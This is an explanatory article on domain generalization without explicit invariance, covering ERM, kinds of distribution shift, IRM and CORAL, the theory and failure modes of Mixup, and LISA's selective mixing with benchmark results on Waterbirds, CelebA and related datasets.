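# Domain generalization without explicit invariance: Mixup, worst-group training, and logit and gradient regularisers

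## What it means to train for an unknown shift

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources, called domains, so that it also predicts well on a domain that supplied no training data. A domain might be one hospital, one camera or one drawing style, and each has its own joint distribution over inputs and labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) gives the standard statement, in which each training domain $d = 1,\dots,m$ yields independent examples $(x,y)$ from a distribution $P_d(X,Y)$, where $x$ is an input such as an image and $y$ is its label. The task is to learn one predictor with low error on domain $m+1$. The learner sees no data from that domain during training, not even unlabelled inputs, whereas in domain adaptation it has unlabelled data from the test domain.

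Unknown shifts are fairly common in practice. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a US online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would stop buying within a year. Its model learnt from customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the retailer launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, far more generous than any earlier discount, and the model then had to score customers who all arrived after the launch. A neural network's AUROC (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The retailer could not have added labelled post-campaign customers to the training set, because the label takes a year to appear.

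### Ordinary training

The default is to ignore the problem. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the examples from all training domains and minimises the average loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ its adjustable parameters. A classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the correct class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the correct class gets probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Multiplying both logits by 3 lowers the loss to about 0.002 without changing the predicted class. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after every prediction is correct,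 just by enlarging the logits.

Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. Many different rules achieve a perfect fit, so we can infer little from it about how a network will behave on unfamiliar data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by classifying the landscape. A network that does this will miss a cow on a beach. The link between pasture and "cow" is a spurious correlation, one that holds in training but need not hold at test time.

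### Kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change. The joint distribution can be factored as $P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$ or as $P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (Akrout, Feriani and colleagues, 2023) names a shift after the factor that changes.

- **Covariate shift:** $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays put. A hospital buys a new scanner and its images come out darker, but the same tumour is still a tumour.
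- **Label shift:** $P(Y)$ changes. In winter a larger share of patients have flu, with the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift:** $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. At the retailer, large discounts sent by email went with customers leaving before the campaign and with customers staying after it.
- **Subpopulation shift:** known groups turn up in new proportions. Waterbirds photographed on land are rare in training and common at test time.

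The retailer had covariate and concept shift at once, which is probably normal. But Akrout and colleagues note that existing algorithms target one kind of shift and assume the others are absent, and that most target covariate shift. Duan and colleagues make the same criticism and add that popular benchmarks leave concept shift largely untested.

Subpopulation shift has the simplest mathematical form. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ over groups $g$ and the test distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, so the group proportions change but the distribution $P_g$ within each group does not. They distinguish four basic types. A spurious correlation ties an attribute to a label in training but not at test time. Attribute imbalance makes some attributes rare in training, and class imbalance does the same to some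 labels. In attribute generalization, an attribute that appears at test time has no training examples. Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples, so this last type fits poorly with the idea of "known groups" and looks much like domain generalization.

Domains and groups are easy to confuse. A domain is a source of data, while a group is a subset on which researchers track performance, often one combination of label and background attribute. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, all present in training, and the main metric is accuracy on the worst one. PACS has four domains, and experimenters withhold one from training to measure accuracy on an unseen kind of picture. Researchers can also treat each domain as a group, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do when they run worst-group training in DomainBed, their benchmark suite.

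### Explicit invariance, the route not taken

Many domain generalization methods add a training term that forces features, predictors or gradients to agree across domains. This is called explicit invariance.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Its practical version multiplies the network's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to that factor. The gradient is zero when no rescaling of the output would lower that domain's loss.

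Correlation alignment (CORAL), as defined in *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016), penalises the distance between the feature covariance matrices of two domains, $\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Sun and Saenko designed it for domain adaptation, where one of the two domains is the test domain and its data are unlabelled. The variant in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) penalises differences in both mean and covariance between every pair of training domains.

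A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what such terms are for. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The best linear predictor of $Y$ from both variables puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, ERM on the pooled data gives $X_2$ more than nine tenths of the weight. A test domain that sets $X_2$ to a million then causes a prediction error of over 900,000. Predicting $Y$ with $X_1$ alone avoids this error, and the coefficient on $X_1$ in that rule is the same in every domain, which is the property that IRM searches for.

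Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example to argue against two other approaches. Matching feature distributions fails because the distribution of the useful variable $X_1$ differs between domains. Minimising the largest error over the training domains also fails because, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain errors, so it still relies on $X_2$. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group, is a method of this second kind. The objection is fair but limited, since group DRO is designed only for new mixtures of its training groups, and a domain where $X_2$ is a million is not such a mixture.

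*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a problem with only two binary inputs on which the practical version of IRM fails. It essentially reproduces the failure with neural networks on Colored MNIST, a dataset that IRM's supporters often use to show its value. These failures make it reasonable to ask how well a model can generalize without an invariance term.

### What "shift-agnostic" leaves open

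People often use "shift-agnostic" loosely to describe the alternatives to explicit invariance. Strictly, a method is shift-agnostic if its objective does not model one particular kind of distribution shift. The word can suggest more than that, so it helps to separate three questions.

Methods differ in whether they model the shift. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and of their labels, does not model how test data will differ. Group DRO is a borderline case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) take the worst case over an uncertainty set, a set of possible test distributions, which they define as all mixtures of the named groups. This models subpopulation shift but leaves the proportions open, so the method can be called agnostic about little beyond which mixture will arrive.

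Methods differ in whether they need domain or group labels. Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, though not at test time. Other methods need none, but domain generalization without domain labels, which Akrout and colleagues call compound domain generalization, is harder than the standard version. A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them, because Yang and colleagues point out that existing algorithms use group labels in the validation data to choose the final model.

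Training for an unknown shift always involves an assumption about that shift, and often nobody can test the assumption in advance. A method's formal guarantee can also be narrower than its label requirements and experiments suggest. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), the basic objective uses class labels but no group or domain labels, and the experiments cover subpopulation shift and shift over time. The guarantee applies when fixed cells of the data change in proportion while the distribution inside each cell stays stable. The method's ability to train without group labels therefore does not mean that the theorem covers every shift.

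The table compares five methods by what they change and which labels they need in training. "Weights" means how much each example counts in the loss, not the network's parameters.

| Method | What it does | What it changes | Labels needed besides class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and of their labels | Data | None; a variant that mixes across domains needs domain labels |
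| Group DRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | Weights | Group labels, for which domain labels can stand in |
| Spectral decoupling | Penalises the squared size of the logits | Loss | None |
| Representation self-challenging | Repeatedly discards the most activated features, so that the network has to use others | Loss, computed on the features that remain | None |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Minimises the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters | Loss | None |

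### The datasets

Six datasets recur in tests of these methods. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI have groups, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by placing bird photographs on new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the background is water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network could get all 56 wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average training accuracy, so the average is a poor guide here.

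CelebA's training set has 162,770 photographs of celebrities' faces. The network has to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images (0.9%).

MultiNLI is a text dataset with 206,175 training examples. Each pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the network classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who produced the data used words such as "never" and "nobody" disproportionately in contradictions. Splitting the three labels by whether an example contains a negation gives six groups, the smallest of which is the 1,521 entailments with a negation. Sagawa and colleagues treat the link between negation and contradiction as a spurious correlation, but Yang and colleagues class the dataset under attribute imbalance alone. They list CelebA under spurious correlation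 and class imbalance, so there may be no reason to expect a method that helps on one dataset to help on the other.

Colored MNIST is an artificial stress test made from handwritten digits. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes its construction. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other. The construction flips each label with a fixed probability, then colours the digit to match the resulting label, except that the colour also flips with a probability that depends on the domain. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), which sorts the digits into even and odd instead, flips labels with probability 0.25 and colours with probability 0.1 to 0.2 in training, then reverses the link between colour and label at test time. In DomainBed, colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases across three domains. Because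 a quarter of the labels are flipped, shape alone can reach 75% accuracy in any domain. Colour alone reaches 80% to 90% in the first two domains but 10% in the third, so minimising average loss on the first two favours colour over shape.

This dataset also partly includes concept shift, which benchmarks are criticised for leaving out. The probability of a label given the whole coloured image changes between domains, even though the probability given the shape stays the same.

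PACS and DomainNet contain real images in different styles. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. DomainNet has 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. Experimenters hold out each domain in turn, train on the rest and test on the held-out domain.

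Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use both but have doubts about them. They see no clear reason why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and they think anyone who needs to classify cartoons would do better to collect and label a few. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving scenes from different cities as more realistic tests.

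## Mixup: training on averages of examples

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced Mixup, the method of training on averaged examples. They take two training examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ at random, write each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, and compute

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

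Each training step draws a new weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. The experimenter chooses $\alpha>0$. When $\alpha$ is small, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so most mixtures are nearly copies of one original. Setting $\alpha=1$ makes every weight equally likely, and a large $\alpha$ makes most mixtures nearly even blends.

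| $\alpha$ | Draws within 0.1 of 0 or 1 | Draws between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 90% |

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixup Regularization* that as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the weight approaches 0 or 1 and Mixup becomes ERM, while as $\alpha$ grows, the weight approaches one half. The best value depends on the data. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues beat ERM with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 and found that large values made the network underfit. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, they used $\alpha=1$.

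Suppose the first image shows a cow, the second shows a camel, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cow image and 100 in the camel image gets brightness $0.7\times200+0.3\times100=170$. The result looks like a cow with a fainter camel on top, and its label is 0.7 cow and 0.3 camel. If these are the only two classes and the network gives "cow" probability $p$, the loss is $-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$. The loss is lowest at $p=0.7$, where it equals 0.61.

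Enlarging the logits raises the loss on this mixture, although it keeps lowering the loss in ordinary training. Logits of 2 for cow and 0 for camel give a loss of 0.73, and tripling them increases it to 1.80. Because the Mixup loss has a lower bound above zero, *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) judges how well a network has been optimised by how close its loss is to that bound.

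Mixup adds almost no computation to training. The usual code shuffles a copy of each batch and mixes it with the original. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tried mixing three or more examples at once and got no further gain.

### Training on a neighbourhood of the data

ERM treats the training set as if it were the whole data distribution. All the probability sits on $n$ isolated points, and the loss puts no direct constraint on the network anywhere else. Vicinal risk minimisation spreads each point over a neighbourhood, or vicinity, draws new examples $(\tilde x_k,\tilde y_k)$ from these neighbourhoods, and minimises the average loss on them:

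$$R_\nu(f)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_k),\tilde y_k\big)$$

Adding a little random noise to every image and flipping or rotating photographs are both ways to train on the neighbourhood of each example. Both keep the label fixed, so someone has to know which changes leave it correct (a mirrored cow is still a cow, but a mirrored "b" is a "d"). Mixup doesn't need this knowledge, because it uses the points on the straight lines from each example to all the others and changes the label along each line.

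Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested which parts of Mixup matter by training one network on CIFAR-10 in many ways, each with two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). At the better of the two strengths, ERM had a test error of 5.18% and Mixup 4.24%. Mixing random pairs only within a class gave 5.23%, and mixing random images from all classes but keeping the label of the nearer one gave 5.17%. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others without changing the image, reached 5.02% at best. Most of the benefit therefore comes from mixing both inputs and labels across classes.

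Mixup also helped on other data, though not in every case. With 200 passes through ImageNet, it cut the error of a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) from 23.6% to 22.1%. On a dataset of spoken commands, it cut the error of a large network from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of a small one from 10.3% to 11.3%. These test sets resemble their training sets, so the results are weak evidence of how Mixup performs on new domains.

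### Why mixing acts on gradients and curvature

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, rewrite the Mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus some extra terms. The argument is easiest to follow with two classes, where $f(x)$ is a single logit, $y$ is 0 or 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(x,y)=h(f(x))-y\,f(x),\qquad h(s)=\log(1+e^{s})$$

The first derivative of $h$ is the predicted probability $p$ that $y=1$, and the second is $p(1-p)$.

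First, get rid of the mixed labels. The loss is linear in $y$, so the loss on a mixture splits into two losses with ordinary labels:

$$\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y)=\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x,y_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde x,y_j)$$

Every pair turns up in both orders, so we can swap the names in the second term and always keep the label $y_i$. This changes the distribution of the weight from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$ to $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)$, which favours the example whose label we kept. In expectation, then, Mixup is the same as training with the original labels on inputs that have moved part of the way towards a random training input $r$:

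$$x_i+a\,(r-x_i),\qquad a=1-\lambda$$

The average move is a third of the way when $\alpha=1$ and a seventh when $\alpha=0.2$.

Next, treat the loss as a function of $a$ and expand it around $a=0$, the original example. The first derivative there is the prediction error $p_i-y_i$ times the slope of the logit in the direction of $r$. The second derivative has one part from the squared slope and one from the curvature. Averaging over all examples and all choices of $r$ gives $L_{\text{mix}}\approx L_{\text{ERM}}+R_1+R_2+R_3$, where

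$$R_1=\frac{\mathbb E[a]}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\,\mathbb E_r[r-x_i]$$

$$R_2=\frac{\mathbb E[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb E_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i))^2\big]$$

$$R_3=\frac{\mathbb E[a^2]}{2n}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\mathbb E_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\big]$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, so it measures how much the logit changes when a pixel changes.

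$R_1$ depends on the logit's slope towards the average training input. $R_2$ is never negative, so it always acts as a penalty. It grows when the logit changes steeply in the direction of other training examples, and it is strongest where the network is unsure. $R_3$ acts on the logit's curvature, but its sign depends on the prediction error and on which way the logit bends, so it does not always penalise curvature.

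The derivation assumes a loss of the form above, with $h$ and $f$ twice differentiable, and drops terms above second order in $a$. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) are not differentiable at some points. Zhang, Deng and colleagues address this by noting that such a network is linear almost everywhere, which makes $R_3$ vanish. They also trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on a toy dataset of two crescents, once with the true Mixup loss and once with the approximation, and the two losses stayed close.

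The approximation describes how Mixup penalises moderately confident networks, but it misses the much stronger penalty on overconfident ones. With a positive example at $x=1$, a negative one at $x=-1$ and a logit of $20x$, both predictions are almost certain, so $p_i-y_i$ and $p_i(1-p_i)$ are nearly zero and the approximate loss is below one millionth. The true Mixup loss with $\alpha=1$ is about 0.85, because points between the two examples have mixed labels and extreme logits.

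Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the expansion to show that the approximate Mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the adversarial loss, which is the loss after the worst small change to each input. For neural networks, the theorem requires the logistic loss, centred inputs whose norms are not too small, a ReLU-type network, and correct predictions on all the training data. The size of the change it covers is proportional to the smallest absolute cosine between any training input and the gradient at that input. In an experiment with 100 random points, this cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, so the theorem covers only small changes.

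The ImageNet experiments from 2017 are consistent with this. Mixup reduced a network's error from 90.7% to 75.2% against an attack that changes the image in one step, but only from 99.9% to 99.6% against an attack with ten steps. A second theorem by Zhang, Deng and colleagues bounds the generalization gap, but only for fresh data from the training distribution.

### Mixing across domains

Plain Mixup pools the domains and pairs examples without regard to where they came from. The inter-domain version makes each pair cross a boundary:

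1. Pick two training domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and draw a batch of equal size from each.
2. Draw $\lambda$ from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$.
3. Mix the first photograph with the first cartoon, the second with the second, and so on, using the same weight for inputs and labels.
4. Compute the loss on the mixtures, update the network, and repeat with another pair of domains.

The domain labels determine only which examples can be mixed. Jin, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance*, describe an earlier method of this kind as one that "implicitly enhanced invariance to domain shifts". This is partly right, because when a photographed cow is mixed with a cartoon cow, the label stays "cow" in every mixture, which discourages the network from changing its answer with the drawing style. But this requires both examples to share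 a class, and with seven equally common classes, as a dataset like PACS could have, only about one random pair in seven does.

Mixup does not impose explicit invariance, because no term in the loss compares the features, predictors or gradients of the two domains. A network can keep features that perfectly reveal the drawing style without increasing the loss, provided that it predicts well on the mixtures. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a method by Palakkadavath and colleagues that does require invariance. Their feature extractor must give the same output when the domain varies, and also when a sample is interpolated with a similar one from another domain.

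In the regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM relies mostly on $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, and a linear model trained with either kind of Mixup relies on $X_2$ exactly as much. All the variables have mean zero. Mixing two independent examples multiplies every variance and covariance by the same factor, $\mathbb E[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2]$, which is 2/3 for $\alpha=1$. Least-squares coefficients depend only on ratios of these quantities, so they do not change. The same is true of the inter-domain version with equal batches, because $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ have the same distribution, so both domains count equally, as they do in pooled training.

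### Does linearity help on a new domain?

The usual case for Mixup on unfamiliar data comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues. They argue that a network which behaves almost linearly between training examples will oscillate less when it predicts outside them, and that linear behaviour is about the simplest there is. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine learning research should test its ideas, files this under heuristics. It proposes a direct test, which is to move along the line between two real examples and plot the logits against the mixing weight. (Strictly, a two-class Mixup target makes the probability linear in $\lambda$. The ideal gap between the logits is then $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, which is close to a straight line only near the middle.)

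Decent evidence supports the first half of the argument, that Mixup makes networks more linear. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared an ERM network with a Mixup network at points between random pairs of training examples. The Mixup network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither example, and its gradients there were smaller. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". They kept the teacher fixed and used Mixup only to train the student. To measure nonlinearity, they compared a network's prediction on a mixture of two examples with the same mixture of its predictions on each. The student became more linear than its teacher, so it cannot have got this property just by copying. Overconfidence fell by an order of magnitude relative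 to their baseline. But these results combine the effects of Mixup and distillation, so they provide little evidence of what Mixup does in ordinary training.

The claim that linearity between training examples helps on a new domain also requires the new inputs to lie near the lines between those examples. The true label must also change along those lines roughly as the mixed label does.

This is sometimes plausible. A scanner that makes every image 30% darker produces $0.7x$, which is what Mixup produces when it blends $x$ with an almost black image at weight 0.3. Training on many such blends gives a network practice with faint versions of objects. It is not plausible for drawing styles, because averaging a photograph with an oil painting gives a double exposure, and no choice of weight turns it into a pencil sketch. It is even less plausible in the regression example, where the test value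 of a million for $X_2$ is far from any line between typical training points.

A network trained with Mixup can still fail on a test input within the region its mixed examples cover, because it may rely on a spurious correlation. For example, if an image of a waterbird on water gets weight 0.7 and one of a landbird on land gets 0.3, the mixed label is 0.7 waterbird and the background is 70% water. The background predicts the label as well as the bird does, so the mixture gives the network no reason to stop using the background. In Waterbirds, random pairing produces mostly mixtures like this, because few training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Choosing the pairs deliberately can change that.

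Linearity seems a reasonable assumption for shifts that resemble fading or blending, but it gives little reason to expect Mixup to help with other shifts.

### Mixtures with the wrong label

The premise about labels can fail inside the training domain too. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example where the true rule is $y=x^2$. Mixing $x=-1$ and $x=1$ in equal parts gives the input 0 and the label 1, but the correct label for 0 is 0. In general, the assigned label is too high by $\lambda(1-\lambda)(x_i-x_j)^2$. A model of the form $b+wx^2$ fits the original data perfectly with $b=0$ and $w=1$, but these values do not minimise the Mixup loss.

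The same thing can happen with images. Suppose the digits on a pocket calculator, which are made from seven bars, are sorted into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A 0 lights every bar except the middle one. A 4 lights the middle bar, the upper left bar and both bars on the right. The average of the two pictures has all seven bars lit, some at half brightness, so it shows an 8. Mixup labels it "0 to 4" with full certainty because both original pictures belong to that class, but the correct label is "5 to 9".

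A mixture can land among real examples of another class, which researchers call manifold intrusion. El-Laham and colleagues include local Mixup in their comparisons, a variant that restricts the mixing to avoid this.

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which Mixup training fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but also proves that it succeeds under mild conditions on the data. Failure can arise when, for example, three points lie on a line, with the outer two in class A and the middle one in class B. A mixture of the outer two can then land on the middle point but be labelled A. Natural images have thousands of dimensions, so a line between two examples is much less likely to pass through a third.

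Mixup can also cause milder conflicts without a collision. In another example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, the input is either −1 or 1, and the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. Logistic regression can match these frequencies exactly. But between the two inputs, the average mixed labels follow a straight line while the logistic curve is S-shaped, so Mixup learns a flatter curve that matches neither frequency. The discrepancy is small in this example. At an input of 0.5, the correct logistic curve gives 0.634 and the average mixed label is 0.625.

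Wrong labels may also explain why Mixup can get worse with long training. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a U-shaped curve on many datasets, with performance starting to decay after many passes through the data. According to the theory it summarises, mixing adds label noise, and the network improves while it fits the clean features, then gets worse as it fits the noise. If so, when to stop training matters more for Mixup than the method's simplicity suggests.

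One response is to stop mixing labels. *InstructMixup* (2026) edits salient patches of an image and keeps the original label, so that the label never conflicts with what the image shows. On CIFAR-100, its expected calibration error (the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) was 2.8%, the lowest of the Mixup methods compared in the paper. The paper attributes this to the unmixed labels, which is plausible, but the method also changes how the images are made.

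### Feature learning and corrupted images

Newer theoretical work is about which features a network learns. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, model an image as a set of patches and give each class two features, such as an aeroplane's nose and tail, either of which is enough to identify the class. Most images contain both features of their class, a few contain only one, and all contain weaker traces of other classes. The network is convolutional, with three layers, and is trained by gradient descent.

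In this model, ordinary training learns only one of each class's two features, so the network misclassifies nearly half of the images that contain only one feature. Random cropping fixes this because it sometimes removes the learned feature, such as the nose, which forces the network to learn the other, such as the tail.

Li and colleagues analyse Mixup using the same relabelling step as in the expansion above. They then treat it as weakening the image's own features by an amount $C_2$ and strengthening foreign ones by $C_3$, with $C_2+C_3<0.6$. They prove that the network's total response to the features of each class is at least $0.6/(0.6-C_2-C_3)$ times as large as under ordinary training. With $C_2=C_3=0.2$, this factor is 3. The stronger response makes correct predictions more likely on images with extra noise. But test accuracy on clean images is the same as under ordinary training,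 so the network still fails on nearly half of the one-feature images.

This matters for domain generalization because, if a new domain hides the feature that the network learnt, the network needs the other one. Nothing in the theorem suggests that Mixup teaches the network that feature. The theorem also assumes that the image's own features stay stronger than the foreign ones, which isn't always true of the real method. With $\alpha=1$, the kept label belongs to the fainter image in a quarter of cases.

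Li and colleagues then trained two image networks, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.69 | 73.75 | 50.65 | 62.28 |
| Mixup | 67.41 | 75.55 | 54.93 | 64.93 |
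| Random cropping | 69.27 | 77.83 | 56.22 | 65.32 |
| Cropping and Mixup | 71.39 | 79.59 | 58.92 | 68.05 |

Mixup helped in all four settings, cropping helped more, and combining them helped most. This order is consistent with the idea that they help in different ways. But the theorem predicts no gain from Mixup on clean images, and the measured gains are 1.8 to 4.3 points. Either ordinary test photographs count as noisy or Mixup has an effect that the model leaves out. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and none of them uses a new domain.

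Corrupted images are a little closer to a real shift. Fog and low contrast are smooth corruptions, which change the whole image gradually, whereas Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. One reason to expect Mixup to help with smooth corruptions is that they resemble the averaging it does in training. Lowering an image's contrast means averaging it with uniform grey, and light fog is roughly an average with pale grey. Independent pixel noise doesn't look like a blend of two photographs, so any protection against it would have to come from the smaller input gradients.

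Some Mixup settings produce strong robustness to corruptions, but *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that these settings can have substantially worse calibration. The paper adds a penalty on gradients to the Mixup loss, which greatly reduced the calibration error and kept most of the robustness. This held for plain Mixup and for two variants, one of which mixes hidden features instead of pixels. The penalty slows training, which removes one of Mixup's advantages.

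Robustness to noise does not seem to require mixed labels. *InstructMixup*, which keeps the original labels, improved on its baseline by 2.47 percentage points on clean ImageNet. The improvement was larger on corrupted images, at 5.48 points with Gaussian noise and 4.01 with random replacement. Because the labels are not mixed, these gains cannot come from teaching the network to interpolate between classes.

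## Choosing which examples to mix

Random pairing does little to break a spurious correlation such as the one between bird and background in Waterbirds. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed LISA, which chooses pairs so that background and label are no longer correlated. LISA generally needs a domain label on each training example, which in Waterbirds is the background.

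### LISA's two pairing rules

LISA uses the ordinary Mixup formula but mixes only pairs that satisfy one of two rules.

The first rule, intra-label LISA, pairs examples with the same label and different domains. Suppose a waterbird on water gets weight 0.7 and a waterbird on land gets 0.3. The mixed background is 70% water and 30% land, but the mixed label is "waterbird" because both original labels were. A different weight would change the background but not the label. LISA mixes landbirds the same way. The weight comes from $\mathrm{Beta}(2,2)$, which is symmetric, so on average the mixed landbirds have as much water behind them as the mixed waterbirds, and the background no longer helps to tell them apart.

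The second rule, intra-domain LISA, pairs examples from the same domain with different labels. For example, mixing a waterbird on land at weight 0.7 with a landbird on land at weight 0.3 gives a label of 0.7 waterbird and 0.3 landbird, and both backgrounds are land. Changing the weight changes the label but not the kind of background, so the network has to use the birds to predict the label.

Each training step uses the first rule with probability $p_{\text{sel}}$ and the second otherwise. It draws a batch, finds each example a partner that the rule permits, mixes each pair and updates the network. Yao and colleagues chose $p_{\text{sel}}$ by cross-validation. They suggest that the second rule helps most when domain and label are strongly linked, and the first when there are many domains or the link is weak. They used both rules equally on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, but only the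 first on CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, with eight demographic identities as domains. The link is about as strong in CivilComments as in Waterbirds, so its strength alone doesn't determine which rule to use.

They also tested on five datasets whose test domains do not appear in training, using only the first rule. On three of these (Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1), they dropped the requirement that the domains differ and mixed any two examples with the same label, because this worked best. Domain and label are only weakly linked in these three datasets, so there was little spurious correlation to remove.

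The mixing operation also varied by dataset. Experiments on several image datasets used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another, and experiments on text mixed the network's internal representations.

### Results on nine datasets

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on the four datasets with subpopulation shift. Upweighting gives small groups more weight in the loss.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
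|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Plain Mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Plain Mixup and upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

On Waterbirds, LISA beat ERM by 25.5 points and plain Mixup by 33, but upweighting without any mixing beat ERM by 24.3. LISA's lead over upweighting is larger on Colored MNIST and CelebA, though combining upweighting with plain Mixup closes most of that gap.

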